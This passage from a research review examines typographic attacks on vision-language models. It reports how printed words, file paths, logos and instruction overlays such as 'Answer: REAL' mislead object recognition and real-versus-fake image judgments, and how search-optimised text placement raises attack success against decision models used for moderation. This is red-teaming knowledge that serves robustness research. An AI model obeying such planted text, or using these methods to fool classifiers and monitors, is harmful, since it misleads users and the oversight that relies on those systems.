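The new encoder's advantage disappeared. Handwriting lowered accuracy by 44 points, compared with 42 for the original. The model also became less accurate with the word covered and on general tests of image understanding, so the new encoder seems to have worked poorly with the rest of the model. Westerhoff and colleagues tested only one small backbone and did not tune the training settings for the new encoder. They call the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't prove that the encoder is unimportant.

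One possible explanation is that the two encoders differ mainly in how they condense their features into an embedding, which LLaVA doesn't use. If the word is equally prominent in both encoders' patch features, swapping the encoders would change little. Researchers could check this by training probes for the object and the word on each encoder's patch features.

Other experiments suggest that changing the encoder can help. Westerhoff and colleagues cite one in which an encoder hardened against manipulated images made LLaVA more robust, including against added text. Liu, Ye and colleagues switched off text-carrying attention heads in the encoders of several LVLMs, which improved the models' answers under attack. The encoder therefore affects an LVLM's robustness, but contrastive test scores are not a reliable way to choose a safer encoder.

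### Two options and one prompt

Offering only two answers makes scores easy to compare, but most people don't use chatbots that way. An LVLM that would have called the object a clock in response to an open-ended question might choose "taxi" when the question suggests it. Another model might pass the test because it can rule out a taxi on a bedside table, even if a note naming a different kind of clock would have fooled it.

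Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used SCAM's photographs without the forced choice. They asked 30 open models yes-or-no questions of the form "is there a [object]?". They had also measured how much each model relies on written words, by pasting words onto 100 ordinary photographs. A word that named an absent object served as the attack, and one that named a present object as the control. The measure was

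reliance = error rate with the misleading word − error rate with the matching word.

Nine models that played no part in designing this measure ranked in nearly the same order by reliance as by how often SCAM's handwritten notes misled them, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). Susceptibility therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, since it also appears with different pictures and without a choice between two labels. However, a rank correlation doesn't show how high the error rates are, and LLaVA-1.5 was an exception because it couldn't read the pasted words.

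The main results also rest on one prompt, which asks only for a letter. Westerhoff and colleagues tried adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks", which made almost no difference. BLISS, the Berlin group behind SCAM, says on the project's website that some other prompt might still work. An obvious candidate is asking for a description first, which more than halved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy drop in Cheng and colleagues' tests. With such a prompt, the LVLMs in SCAM might do better than they do in the table.

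SCAM's attack words also make the test easier because they are unrelated to the object, and Qraitem and colleagues showed that words for similar categories mislead models far more. Lu and colleagues ran both tests on the same models. GPT-4.1-mini scored 99.1% on SCAM's handwritten notes but 54.8% on Qraitem and colleagues' attacks, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.7% and 17.1%. Part of the gap comes from the second test's harder pictures, since breeds and aircraft types are difficult to tell apart even without text. But a model that scores near 100% on SCAM can still be vulnerable to other typographic attacks.

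All the notes in SCAM are in English. A multilingual version of SigLIP's ViT-B-16 scored 89.7%, almost 9 points more than the standard version at the same image resolution. It may have learned to read English less thoroughly because its captions came in many languages. In that case, its advantage could shrink or vanish with notes in German or Chinese.

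## Do the models of late 2025 and 2026 still give way to misleading text?

SCAM compares many models on the same photographs, but it covers only one period, and the best models score close to the maximum. Other evidence, collected over time, is needed to tell whether the weakness has outlasted the models in which researchers first found it.

"Persistence" can mean only that some current model still gives way to misleading text, which a single well-controlled test can establish. Showing that the weakness is as strong as ever, or that it is fading, requires testing successive versions of one model family with the same images, prompt and scoring. If the family changes too, the effect of time gets mixed up with differences in training data, size and image encoder.

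The series also needs clean scores. If C is a version's clean accuracy and A its accuracy under attack, the change in vulnerability from an old version to a new one is

D = (C_new − A_new) − (C_old − A_old).

If clean accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and attacked accuracy from 50% to 60%, D is zero, because the new version is better at the task but still loses 30 points to the attack. A negative D means the newer version loses less.

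SCAM tests an older and a newer model from each of two families. Misleading handwriting lowers accuracy about 3 points less in LLaVA-1.6 7B than in LLaVA-1.5 7B, and about 17 points less in Llama 4 Scout than in Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, although the two Llama models also differ in design. Researchers have mostly tested GPT, Claude, Gemini and InternVL one version at a time, with images and prompts that change from study to study.

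GPT-4V and GPT-4.1-mini are both vulnerable to typographic attacks. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, GPT-4V's accuracy fell to 31.8% under the strongest attack. GPT-4.1-mini scored 54.8% when Lu and colleagues ran attacks from the same collection in 2026. However, Lu and colleagues used their own prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini is a small model rather than the successor to GPT-4V, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure how much the vulnerability changed.

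### Reading and ignoring text in the same scene

The best within-family comparison for recent models comes from RIO-Bench (Read-or-Ignore Benchmark). In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of typographic attacks reward a model for ignoring text altogether. They designed RIO-Bench so that a model has to use the text for one question and ignore it for another about the same scene.

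Waseda and colleagues started from TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions that require reading. The photographs come from Open Images, which also labels the objects in each picture, so the researchers could add an object question to every photograph. Each photograph appears with and without an attack for both kinds of question, which makes four cases per scene. The test set has 3,166 photographs.

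The object question is "Which object is present in the image?", with one correct option and three wrong ones. The wrong options differ in how closely they are related to the true object in the Open Images class hierarchy. One shares its parent category, one shares only its grandparent, and one is more distant. For a fire hydrant, for example, "traffic sign" is a close relative. The attack word is always one of the wrong options. Waseda and colleagues call the attack hard when it uses the closest relative and easy when it uses the most distant. The software prints the word in one of eight bright colours at a random place, without covering any writing already in the scene. The options stay the same when the attack word is absent, so they can't explain a fall in accuracy when it is added.

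The reading question needs a different attack because the model is supposed to read the text in the picture. The language model Llama 3 wrote a short phrase that suited the question but contradicted the answer, such as "Go" where the sign reads "Stop". Waseda and colleagues then divided the picture into a seven-by-seven grid and sorted the cells by distance from the text containing the answer. They discarded the nearest third, where even a person might not know which text the question referred to, and placed the phrase in the middle third (hard) or the farthest third (easy). A model's answer gets full marks if it matches the answers of at least three of ten human annotators.

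The table gives clean and attacked scores for the six models as released by their developers. The attacked scores are averages over the difficulty levels.

| Model | Objects, four options | Objects, open question | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.5% → 73.7% | 56.0 → 35.3 | 49.5% → 45.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 92.5% → 68.3% | 56.5 → 42.3 | 54.5% → 49.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 95.5% → 59.2% | 57.6 → 13.0 | 65.5% → 56.2% |
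| SmolVLM 2B | 92.1% → 51.3% | 53.7 → 31.9 | 72.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96.9% → 65.9% | 59.6 → 26.0 | 84.6% → 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.1% → 72.4% | 58.7 → 29.4 | 84.0% → 78.9% |

All six models recognize the objects almost perfectly in clean photographs but lose 20 to 41 points when a wrong name appears. Misleading phrases in the reading task cause much smaller drops, of 4 to 9 points. In that task, the image also contains writing that answers the question directly, and the misleading phrase is never very close to it.

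RIO-Bench has no random-text control, but comparing its three difficulty levels partly serves the same purpose. The software chooses the word's position, colour and size in the same way at every level, so on average an easy word should hide about as much of the object as a hard one. Qwen2.5-VL scores 71.5% with easy words and 58.0% with hard ones, and at least that 13.5-point difference must come from what the words mean. LLaVA-1.5 7B loses only 4.4 points between easy and hard.

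Lu and colleagues tested this more directly on 600 attacked images, 200 each from SCAM, the self-generated attacks and SceneTAP, whose added words blend into the scene. They altered only the area with the attack word. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B together averaged 88.9% accuracy on the clean images and 57.1% on the attacked ones. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the word, or changing its font, raised accuracy to only 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. Some changes in the second group deleted the writing altogether, so the 86.6% average does not isolate the effect of meaning, but others left words or meaningless characters in the same place.

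### From Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL

Qwen2.5-VL came out in early 2025 and Qwen3-VL in the autumn of that year. On the four-option object questions, the attack costs the older model 31.0 points and the newer one 23.7, so D is −7.3 points. In other words, the attack turns at least 32% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers into wrong ones, and at least 25% of Qwen3-VL's. ("At least", because an attack can also make a wrong answer right, which hides some of the damage.)

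The newer model does better at every level, by 5 points with easy words, 6 with medium and 8 with hard. With 3,166 photographs per level, the margin of error for a single score is under 2 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The two models score almost the same on the clean reading questions, so poorer reading doesn't explain the gains either. Qwen3-VL seems somewhat better at ignoring words it can read.

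The open questions show less improvement. Here the model has to list the objects it sees, and it gets no options. To score an answer, Waseda and colleagues use CLIP's text encoder to find the five class names closest to it:

score = 1 if a true class is among the five, minus 1 if the attack word is among them.

An answer that names both the object and the attack word therefore scores zero. Scores are averaged over all photographs and multiplied by 100. Under attack, Qwen3-VL scores 29.4 and Qwen2.5-VL scores 26.0. With hard attack words, they score nearly the same, at 15.8 and 14.0.

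The scoring probably exaggerates the damage from hard words. A hard word names something similar to the true object, so it can be among the five nearest names even when the model never mentions it. Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL to ignore attack words. It answers 99.7% of the hard four-option questions correctly, but its score on the open questions still falls from 59.2 with easy words to 44.0 with hard ones. The multiple-choice results are therefore the safer basis for comparing the two Qwen models.

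This comparison covers only one step between generations in one model family. The newer model is also slightly larger (the results table lists it as 7B, but the text names the 8B version), and its developers changed its training and design. The improvement is real but partial, and it doesn't show whether GPT or Claude improved at the same rate.

### When the test decides which model looks better

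Of the six models, LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 2023, scores highest under attack on RIO-Bench's four-option questions, ahead of models two years newer. Plotting these scores against release dates could give the impression that models have become more vulnerable.

But Waseda and colleagues also ran four of the models on TypoD, the dataset of Cheng and colleagues, with two options per question. There, the attack lowers LLaVA-1.5 7B from 94.9% to 62.2% and Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 86.8% to 73.9%. The order is reversed:

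| Accuracy drop | RIO-Bench | TypoD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | 19.8 points | 32.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) | 31.0 points | 12.9 points |

One possible reason is that LLaVA reads poorly. It answers fewer than half of the reading questions in RIO-Bench, and it shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which also shrinks the attack word. In TypoD the words may be easier for it to read. The attacks also differ, since TypoD's wrong object names are random, while RIO-Bench's are often related to the true object. If two models can rank in a different order on different tests, comparing an old model's score on an old test with a new model's score on a new test can't establish a trend.

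Attacks have also become stronger. Researchers first used arbitrary words, then the names of objects similar to the true one, and later had software search for the most effective wording and placement. The models could therefore have improved even if the attacks' success rate stayed constant over several years.

### More models on RIO-Bench

Liu and colleagues, who located text-reading heads without using class labels, tested their method on the same object questions in 2026. To do so they first measured the unmodified models:

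| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.0% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 44.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49.9% | 48.7% | 46.1% | 48.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 63.9% | 60.8% | 50.1% | 58.2% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 57.0% | 55.7% | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 68.3% | 65.7% | 54.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 74.2% | 71.2% | 64.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | 67.3% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 65.0% |

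The scores in the table are scores under attack, and random guessing would give 25%. One can't calculate the drop without a clean score for the same model and prompt. But all six models that Waseda and colleagues tested scored between 92% and 97% on the clean questions, and there is little reason to think that Gemma or InternVL would do much worse. Most of the gap between that range and the scores in the table is probably due to the attack.

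Both studies tested Qwen3-VL 8B. Waseda and colleagues measured an attacked accuracy of 72.4% and Liu and colleagues 70.1%, and their results differed by 1 to 3 points at each level. The result reproduces fairly well, and the difference gives an idea of how much a score can shift when another group runs the same benchmark. With the lower figure, Qwen3-VL's gain over Qwen2.5-VL would be about 4 points instead of 6.5.

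InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL both date from the second half of 2025, so misleading text still leads open models of that period to wrong answers on ordinary object questions. Larger versions of a model are not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

### Misleading text in video

The 2026 results for Gemini come from video. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added misleading speech or on-screen text to clips and asked questions about them. They picked a wrong answer at random as the attack's target and counted how often the model gave that answer. The count covers all clips, including those where the model would have chosen it without the attack, so each rate has to be compared with the rate for unaltered clips.

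The table shows the effect of on-screen text. For MMA-Bench, it includes only the questions about what is visible, which have 49 possible labels. WorldSense is a multiple-choice test of reasoning about video and sound together.

| Share of answers that match the attack's target | MMA-Bench, visual questions | WorldSense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.0% → 50.3% | 17.7% → 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 0.0% → 5.8% | 14.6% → 49.8% |
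| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0.0% → 1.5% | 10.0% → 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.2% → 2.6% | 9.5% → 56.7% |

The same Gemini models look almost immune on MMA-Bench and very vulnerable on WorldSense. Part of the reason must be the difficulty of the questions, since misleading text influences a model more easily when the other evidence is weak. On unaltered clips, the three Gemini models get about 97% of the visual MMA-Bench questions right, but only 60% to 69% of those in WorldSense.

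The wording probably matters too. In the spoken version of the attack, the voice named an object in MMA-Bench ("This is an object of …") but stated an answer in WorldSense ("The answer is: …"). If the on-screen text followed the same pattern, the WorldSense attack supplied an answer rather than just a misleading label. A model that accepts a stated answer may be treating the text as a hint from whoever set the question, which is closer to obeying the text than to misidentifying an object.

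Chen and Ghadiyaram also put the misleading content into the typed prompt, with the same target. This comes close to the comparison of typed and printed words that the work on "blind faith in text" lacked. On WorldSense, the typed version was slightly more effective for Qwen2.5-Omni (76.9%, against 73.2% on screen) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.6% against 41.0%). The on-screen version was more effective for Gemini 3.7 Flash (56.7%, against 53.8% typed) and especially for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (49.8% against 36.6%). Misleading words can evidently influence these models without being typed into the prompt.

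Gemini 3.7 Flash answers more WorldSense questions correctly than 3.1 Flash-Lite on unaltered clips, but it follows on-screen text more often. The two models belong to different product lines, so the comparison does not show that Gemini became more vulnerable from one version to the next.

### Models that return decisions instead of text

*VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines typed decision models, which return answers of a specified data type instead of sentences. The software that calls the model specifies the type, for example a choice from a list or a number on a scale, and the model usually returns probabilities with its answer. Such models are cheap and fast, and developers use them for tasks such as content moderation and controlling other AI systems. The main model in the study is Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI.

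The benchmark has 800 images with four questions each: whether a statement is true, which option is correct, what score the image deserves and where an object is. Zeng and colleagues tried four kinds of image manipulation and report each separately. They kept only manipulations that left the right answer unchanged. The typographic kind uses misleading statements, questions, worked examples or invented dialogues between a user and an assistant.

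With fixed settings for the text, the attack success rate on multiple-choice questions ranged from 20.5% for Valen-Decision-1.5-4B to 61.2% for SubQ Snap 1.2. Jev's rate was 43.2%. Ordinary instability can't explain these rates, since harmless inputs changed fewer than 2% of the answers to such questions.

Zeng and colleagues then used a program to search for better settings, guided by the probabilities that the model returned. The program varied the format, font, size, colour and position of the text, then kept the settings that worked and recombined them. The success rate on multiple-choice questions rose to 49.5% for Jev and to 80.6% for SubQ Snap. On true-or-false questions, SubQ Snap and another model, Drex Max v1.1, both reached 99.0%.

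Rates after a search shouldn't be set beside rates from a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79%.

Repeated attempts on an image raise the success rate even if the model is no weaker than before, though the gain is smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent. The search needed about seven queries per image for Jev.

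A deployed system may face an attacker who can't experiment on each image. Zeng and colleagues therefore chose one set of settings on training images and applied it unchanged to new ones. The typographic version misled Jev on 27.2% of multiple-choice questions and averaged 20.6% across the four question types. That average was the lowest of the four kinds of manipulation, and drawing attention to the wrong object or rotating the picture worked about twice as well. Oddly, 27.2% is well below the 43.2% from the earlier fixed settings, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain the gap in their main text.

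VisualJevBench shows that products from 2026 can still give way to text in images, including products whose answers other software may act on without a person reading them. It tests only one version of each model, so it cannot show how susceptibility changes between versions. Some of the attack texts are invented dialogues, so its typographic results do not separate undue trust in text from obedience to it.

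### Text that the newest models fail to read

DecoyBench, the test by İncidelen and colleagues, includes three of the best-known commercial model families. The task is to transcribe text from images in which an outlined text and a shaded text overlap. The images contain no object for the text to contradict, so the test involves no typographic attack. The results are evidence of misreading in current models, but they can't show whether those models let text override a picture.

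The six models were GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each was the newest model in its product line available to İncidelen and colleagues. People read the shaded text in 96.3% of the full-size images, while no model read it in more than 1%. When the images were shrunk, the models read the text in 93.7% to 100% of them.

When the guided prompt explained that there were two texts and how to separate them, the Gemini models usually reported two. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from an average of 1.02 texts per image to 1.87, but it transcribed the shaded text exactly in only 0.7% of the images. Sometimes a model picked up a few correct letters and filled in the rest with plausible ones. More often, the second text was unrelated to anything in the picture, although the instructions said not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely reported a second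 text (an average of 1.02 texts per image). For a user, an invented text is arguably worse than a missing one, because nothing marks it as invented.

For typographic attacks, this is mainly a reason to interpret good scores cautiously. If a model resists a misleading word only because it can't read the word at one image size, that resistance may vanish when the image is resized.

DecoyBench is fairly narrow in scope. All 300 images use one style of one font, which its designer made to hide messages from AI models while leaving them legible to people. All the texts are in English, and only ten people took part, with two reading each set of 60 images. İncidelen and colleagues did not test either layer by itself at full size, so they can't say whether the models would have read the shading without the outlines. The results on low-resolution images suggest that the models would have, but shrinking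 a picture changes more than the outlines.

### Results by release date

Misleading text still affects open models from late 2025 and commercial ones from 2026. Lee and colleagues also misled models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 about whether images were real. There is very little evidence on whether newer models are more or less vulnerable than older ones. Results for three pairs of successive versions (LLaVA, Llama and Qwen) suggest a smaller loss in the newer model, but the loss remains substantial in each pair. None of these studies includes the largest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in the autumn of 2026, so the results can't establish whether those models are still vulnerable.

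The table lists selected models by year of release. Only rows with the same letter are comparable, because they share images, prompt and scoring. A dash means that the main results don't include a clean score. Scores are accuracies, except in groups D and E, where lower is better. Group D shows the share of answers that match the attack's target, and group E shows the share of initially correct answers that the attack made wrong.

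| Released | Model | Test | Clean | Attacked | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4V | Self-generated attacks, category and description | 72.7% | 31.8% | A |
| 2023 | LLaVA-1.5 7B | RIO-Bench, four options | 93.5% | 73.7% | B |
| 2024 | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | RIO-Bench, four options | 95.5% | 59.2% | B |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | RIO-Bench, four options | 96.9% | 65.9% | B |
| 2025 | Gemma 3 12B | RIO-Bench, second study | – | 48.2% | C |
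| 2025 | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | WorldSense, on-screen text | 17.7% | 73.2% | D |
| 2025 | InternVL3.5 8B | RIO-Bench, second study | – | 58.2% | C |
| 2025 | Qwen3-VL 8B | RIO-Bench, four options | 96.1% | 72.4% | B |
| 2025 | Qwen3-VL 8B | RIO-Bench, second study | – | 70.1% | C |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | WorldSense, on-screen text | 10.0% | 41.0% | D |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | WorldSense, on-screen text | 9.5% | 56.7% | D |
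| 2026 | Jev 1.14.0 | VisualJevBench, multiple choice, fixed settings | – | 43.2% | E |

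## Do larger models and step-by-step reasoning resist better?

Newer models are usually larger, and many can write out their reasoning before they answer. The evidence on whether these changes help is mixed. Westerhoff and colleagues concluded that a larger language backbone makes an LVLM more robust when it names objects, and LLaVA-1.5 did much better on TypoD when it had to describe the picture first. But in September 2026, Lee and colleagues tested models on judging whether a picture was real or AI-generated. They reported that reasoning generally made models easier to mislead, and that larger models were often easier to mislead too.

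### Judging whether a picture is real

Lee and colleagues took 1,250 real and 1,250 generated images from a collection called Ivy-Fake, and 909 real and 1,000 generated ones from another called GenImage. They printed text at the top centre of each picture, in black or white, with a font size of 6% of the picture's shorter side. Real pictures got text suggesting that they were fake, and generated ones got text suggesting that they were real. There were four kinds of overlay:

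- a class label, such as "REAL"
- an instruction, such as "Answer: REAL"
- a file path containing the word "real" or "fake"
- a logo, either that of the photo agency Getty Images (to suggest "real") or that of Google's Gemini (to suggest "fake").

The random-text control has the same number of characters as the instruction, so the comparison between those two is the cleanest. These are the results for the two commercial models on Ivy-Fake, with success rates based only on pictures that the model got right when clean:

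| | GPT-5.4, real images | GPT-5.4, generated images | Claude Sonnet 5, real images | Claude Sonnet 5, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.20% | 48.72% | 97.92% | 41.76% |
| Success of random words | 6.67% | 3.94% | 8.91% | 6.90% |
| Success of class label | 32.92% | 45.16% | 60.95% | 37.16% |
| Success of instruction | 32.51% | 57.80% | 35.38% | 40.23% |
| Success of file path | 79.51% | 17.41% | 97.39% | 13.79% |
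| Success of logo | 41.40% | 45.98% | 30.80% | 31.80% |

A file path containing "fake" made Sonnet 5 reject nearly every real photograph it had previously accepted. Random words did so in fewer than one in ten cases, so the path's content must account for most of the effect. The path's rates were similar on real images from GenImage, at 83.00% for GPT-5.4 and 94.99% for Sonnet 5.

In the other direction, passing generated images off as real, the path was the weakest of the four attacks on both models, and the instruction worked best on Ivy-Fake. An earlier test cited by Lee and colleagues used a file path to try to make GPT-4o classify deepfakes as real, and succeeded in only 6.6% of cases. The newer results suggest that a path is poorly suited to that purpose. But the asymmetry isn't inherent to file paths, because it reversed against the specialised detector Ivy-xDetector, where the path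 succeeded on 57% of generated images and only 10% of real ones.

The success rates on generated images should also be read alongside the clean scores, because Sonnet 5 called 58% of these images real before anyone had added text. The instruction changed the answer on 40% of the remaining 42%, which would leave only about a quarter of the generated images correctly identified.

### The same model with and without reasoning

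Three of the models, the detector BusterX++ and the open models Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.6V-Flash, can answer directly or reason first using the same weights. Four attacks, two directions and two collections give 16 comparisons per model, or 48 in total. The attack success rate was higher in reasoning mode in 42 of them. The count excludes GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 because Lee and colleagues tested each in only one mode.

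BusterX++ was more vulnerable with reasoning in all 16 comparisons, and each of the other two models was more vulnerable in 13. The size of the effect varied widely, as the results for Ivy-Fake show. Each cell gives the value for direct answers, then the value with reasoning.

| | Qwen3.8, real images | Qwen3.8, generated images | GLM-4.6V-Flash, real images | GLM-4.6V-Flash, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
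| Clean accuracy | 93.0% → 77.4% | 51.5% → 53.0% | 93.4% → 95.8% | 39.4% → 39.0% |
| Random words | 15.8% → 24.6% | 4.7% → 14.6% | 15.8% → 15.4% | 2.4% → 2.3% |
| Class label | 42.4% → 87.1% | 43.3% → 68.8% | 81.9% → 77.4% | 5.9% → 6.0% |
| Instruction | 35.3% → 91.8% | 49.5% → 82.2% | 93.0% → 93.0% | 13.0% → 13.4% |
| File path | 89.9% → 99.2% | 12.6% → 22.2% | 90.7% → 98.4% | 6.5% → 7.4% |
| Logo | 48.4% → 74.8% | 27.0% → 45.6% | 3.5% → 6.3% | 4.7% → 4.7% |

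Six of GLM's 13 increases across both collections are smaller than one percentage point. The 48 comparisons reuse the same three models and the same pictures, so they amount to far fewer than 48 independent tests. Reasoning made two models much more vulnerable on Ivy-Fake and barely changed the third.

Some of Qwen3.8's increase is unrelated to the meaning of the text. In reasoning mode, random words also changed more verdicts and the model was less accurate on clean photographs, which suggests that its correct verdicts were already less secure. Subtracting the effect of random words gives a rough estimate of the instruction's own effect, which on real images was 19 points without reasoning and 67 points with it. General instability can therefore explain only a small part of the increase.

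A greater tendency to answer "fake" cannot explain the increase either. On generated images, where the attack pushes towards "real", Qwen3.8's clean accuracy was almost the same in both modes, but the instruction's success rate still rose by 33 points.

On GenImage, reasoning increased the share of generated images that Qwen3.8 recognized from 65.5% to 76.6%, and three of the four attacks on those images became less effective. The logo attack's success rate fell from 50% to 26%. Only the instruction attack's success rate rose, from 51% to 64%.

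### Three sizes of Qwen3.5

To study the effect of model size, Lee and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all in reasoning mode. They used 100 real and 100 generated images from Ivy-Fake that both Ivy-xDetector and Veritas++ had classified correctly. In seven of ten settings, one of the two larger models had the highest attack success rate.

That count is very weak evidence. If size made no difference and each of the three models were equally likely to do best, one of the two larger ones would lead in about 6.7 of the ten settings. Two of the ten settings are random-text controls, including one of the seven where a larger model led.

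Separating the two directions is more informative. The success rates here are plain means over the four attacks, without the control:

| | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, clean accuracy | 90% | 83% | 80% |
| Real images, mean success rate | 67.8% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| Generated images, clean accuracy | 50% | 66% | 88% |
| Generated images, mean success rate | 59.0% | 53.8% | 57.1% |

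The increase occurs only on real images, between the 4B and 9B models. It is unlikely to be chance, since the class label alone misled the 4B model on 57% of 90 photographs and the 9B model on 90% of 83. On generated images, the mean shows no trend, and individual attacks changed in different directions. The instruction's success rate went from 74% to 91% and then 86%, while the logo's went from 64% to 29% and then 40%. The 4B model's rates on generated images are based on 50 images, so their margin of error is about 14 points.

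The clean scores suggest another explanation for the increase on real images. Larger models recognize more of the generated images but accept fewer of the real ones, so they are more inclined to answer "fake" in general, and added text can more easily lead them to that answer. The control fits this explanation. With random words, the success rate on real images rises from 14% to 20% between 4B and 27B, and on generated images it falls from 16% to 8%. Lee and colleagues point out that these changes are modest compared with those for meaningful text, and suspect that the meaning of the text influences larger models more. Both explanations may be right. The verdicts alone can't separate them, but the probability that each model gives to "fake" before and after the text is added might.

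### Larger models in other tests

A good deal of evidence supports the other side. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 models, with open ones ranging from 1 to 110 billion parameters. They adapted conflict tasks from psychology, such as the Stroop test, in which a person names the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue. In one variant, a photograph of a tennis racket carries the word "skateboard", while in the comparison version the printed word matches the object.

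On the simpler tasks, conflicting cues lowered accuracy in small models, while large models scored about the same with conflicting and matching cues. Wang and colleagues also built harder versions that add a second, independent conflict. On these, small models were no better than chance whatever the cues. Large models did better than chance when the cues matched, but conflicting cues misled them into scoring worse than chance.

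This could reconcile the two sets of findings, though nobody has tested it directly. Naming a racket is easy, so extra capacity goes into getting it right despite the label. Detecting generated images is hard, and a larger model may be able to use the text but not yet able to outweigh it with visual evidence. The comparison also doesn't isolate size, because the 47 models come from different families with different training.

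Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, likewise credit scale and instruction tuning with reducing interference in the Stroop test. Their evidence is a single model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which is barely larger than the versions of LLaVA and InstructBLIP they compare it with. On 90 images of colour words in a conflicting colour, it named the ink colour correctly 60.0% of the time with a short prompt and 31.1% with a longer prompt that told it to ignore the written word. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across nine other variants of the prompt. Because accuracy varies so much with wording, results from one model can't show much about scale.

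A test of the opposite conflict gives a mixed answer on size. In the SceneFaith benchmark of Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, the writing is the truth and the scene is misleading. A sign next to a dolphin might read "dolphiin", and the model has to return exactly what the sign says. The benchmark has 781 such images, all generated. For the versions of Qwen3-VL that answer without reasoning, the results were:

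| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transcription | 62.2% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| Normal spelling instead | 19.5% | 27.5% | 32.4% |
| Other error | 18.3% | 11.5% | 6.4% |

Larger models didn't transcribe more signs correctly than smaller ones, but they made more errors that suited the scene and fewer of other kinds. One would expect this if a more capable model uses more of the information in a picture, including the part that misleads it.

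Some apply the same reasoning to reading, arguing that a model that reads better takes in more of a misleading text and so can be misled more. Lee and colleagues' results are compatible with that. On two specialised detectors, the average success rate rose from 23% to 37% as the font grew from 2% to 10% of the picture's shorter side, and from 13% to 34% as opacity went from 5% to 95%. But these results only show the effect of making the text more legible. Lee and colleagues did not measure how well the Qwen3.5 models read, so it remains a conjecture that the larger ones were misled because they read better.

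### Strong and weak visual evidence

The S-shaped curve described earlier implies that the same overlay should shift a model's answer far more when the visual evidence is weak, as it may be for authenticity, than when it is strong, as it is for a clock.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tested this idea under controlled conditions, with coloured shapes and a typed sentence that contradicted the picture. They could make the picture harder by shrinking or partly hiding the shape, and the sentence harder by replacing "the square is blue" with a comparison to the wings of a morpho butterfly. They then measured how uncertain a model was about each source on its own, using the entropy of its answer:

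H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of each possible answer token. H is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more answers. The relative uncertainty of text (t) and image (v) is

ΔH = 2 · (H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v).

If H_t is 0.5 and H_v is 1.5, ΔH is −1, so the model is much surer of the text. In all six open models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. The models differed in their balance point, the value of ΔH at which they followed the two sources equally often. It was near zero or above for the LLaVA models but below zero for the Qwen models, which had to be clearly surer of the text before they followed it half the time.

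This establishes the principle for typed text and simple shapes. The evidence is less direct for text printed in the image. In Wang and colleagues' tests, accuracy at recognizing objects was 97.7% when the word on the photograph matched the object and 81.3% when it conflicted, a loss of 16 points. For softer properties, such as whether a cake is fancy or plain or whether a person looks elated or miserable, accuracy fell by 41 points, from 97.1% to 56.2%. (The paper's running text gives somewhat larger losses for both, but a similar gap between them.) Because the comparison is with a matching word and not with a clean photograph, part of each loss may come from the absence of a helpful hint. A word like "plain" on a picture of a cake could also be read as a comment on the cake, while "skateboard" on a picture of a racket could not be read as a comment on the racket.

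Lee and colleagues' data allow another check that they did not do. Most of their models recognize generated images better in one collection than in the other. If the strength of visual evidence matters, the attacks should succeed less often in the collection whose images a model recognizes better. The right-hand column gives the unweighted mean over the four attacks on generated images.

| Ivy-Fake → GenImage | Clean accuracy on generated images | Mean attack success rate |
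|---|---|---|
| Ivy-xDetector | 80.9% → 99.8% | 59.5% → 26.5% |
| Veritas++ | 40.4% → 84.0% | 50.9% → 44.1% |
| BusterX++, direct | 41.9% → 71.0% | 24.1% → 12.8% |
| BusterX++, reasoning | 55.2% → 93.2% | 47.5% → 21.1% |
| Qwen3.8, direct | 51.5% → 65.5% | 33.1% → 40.5% |
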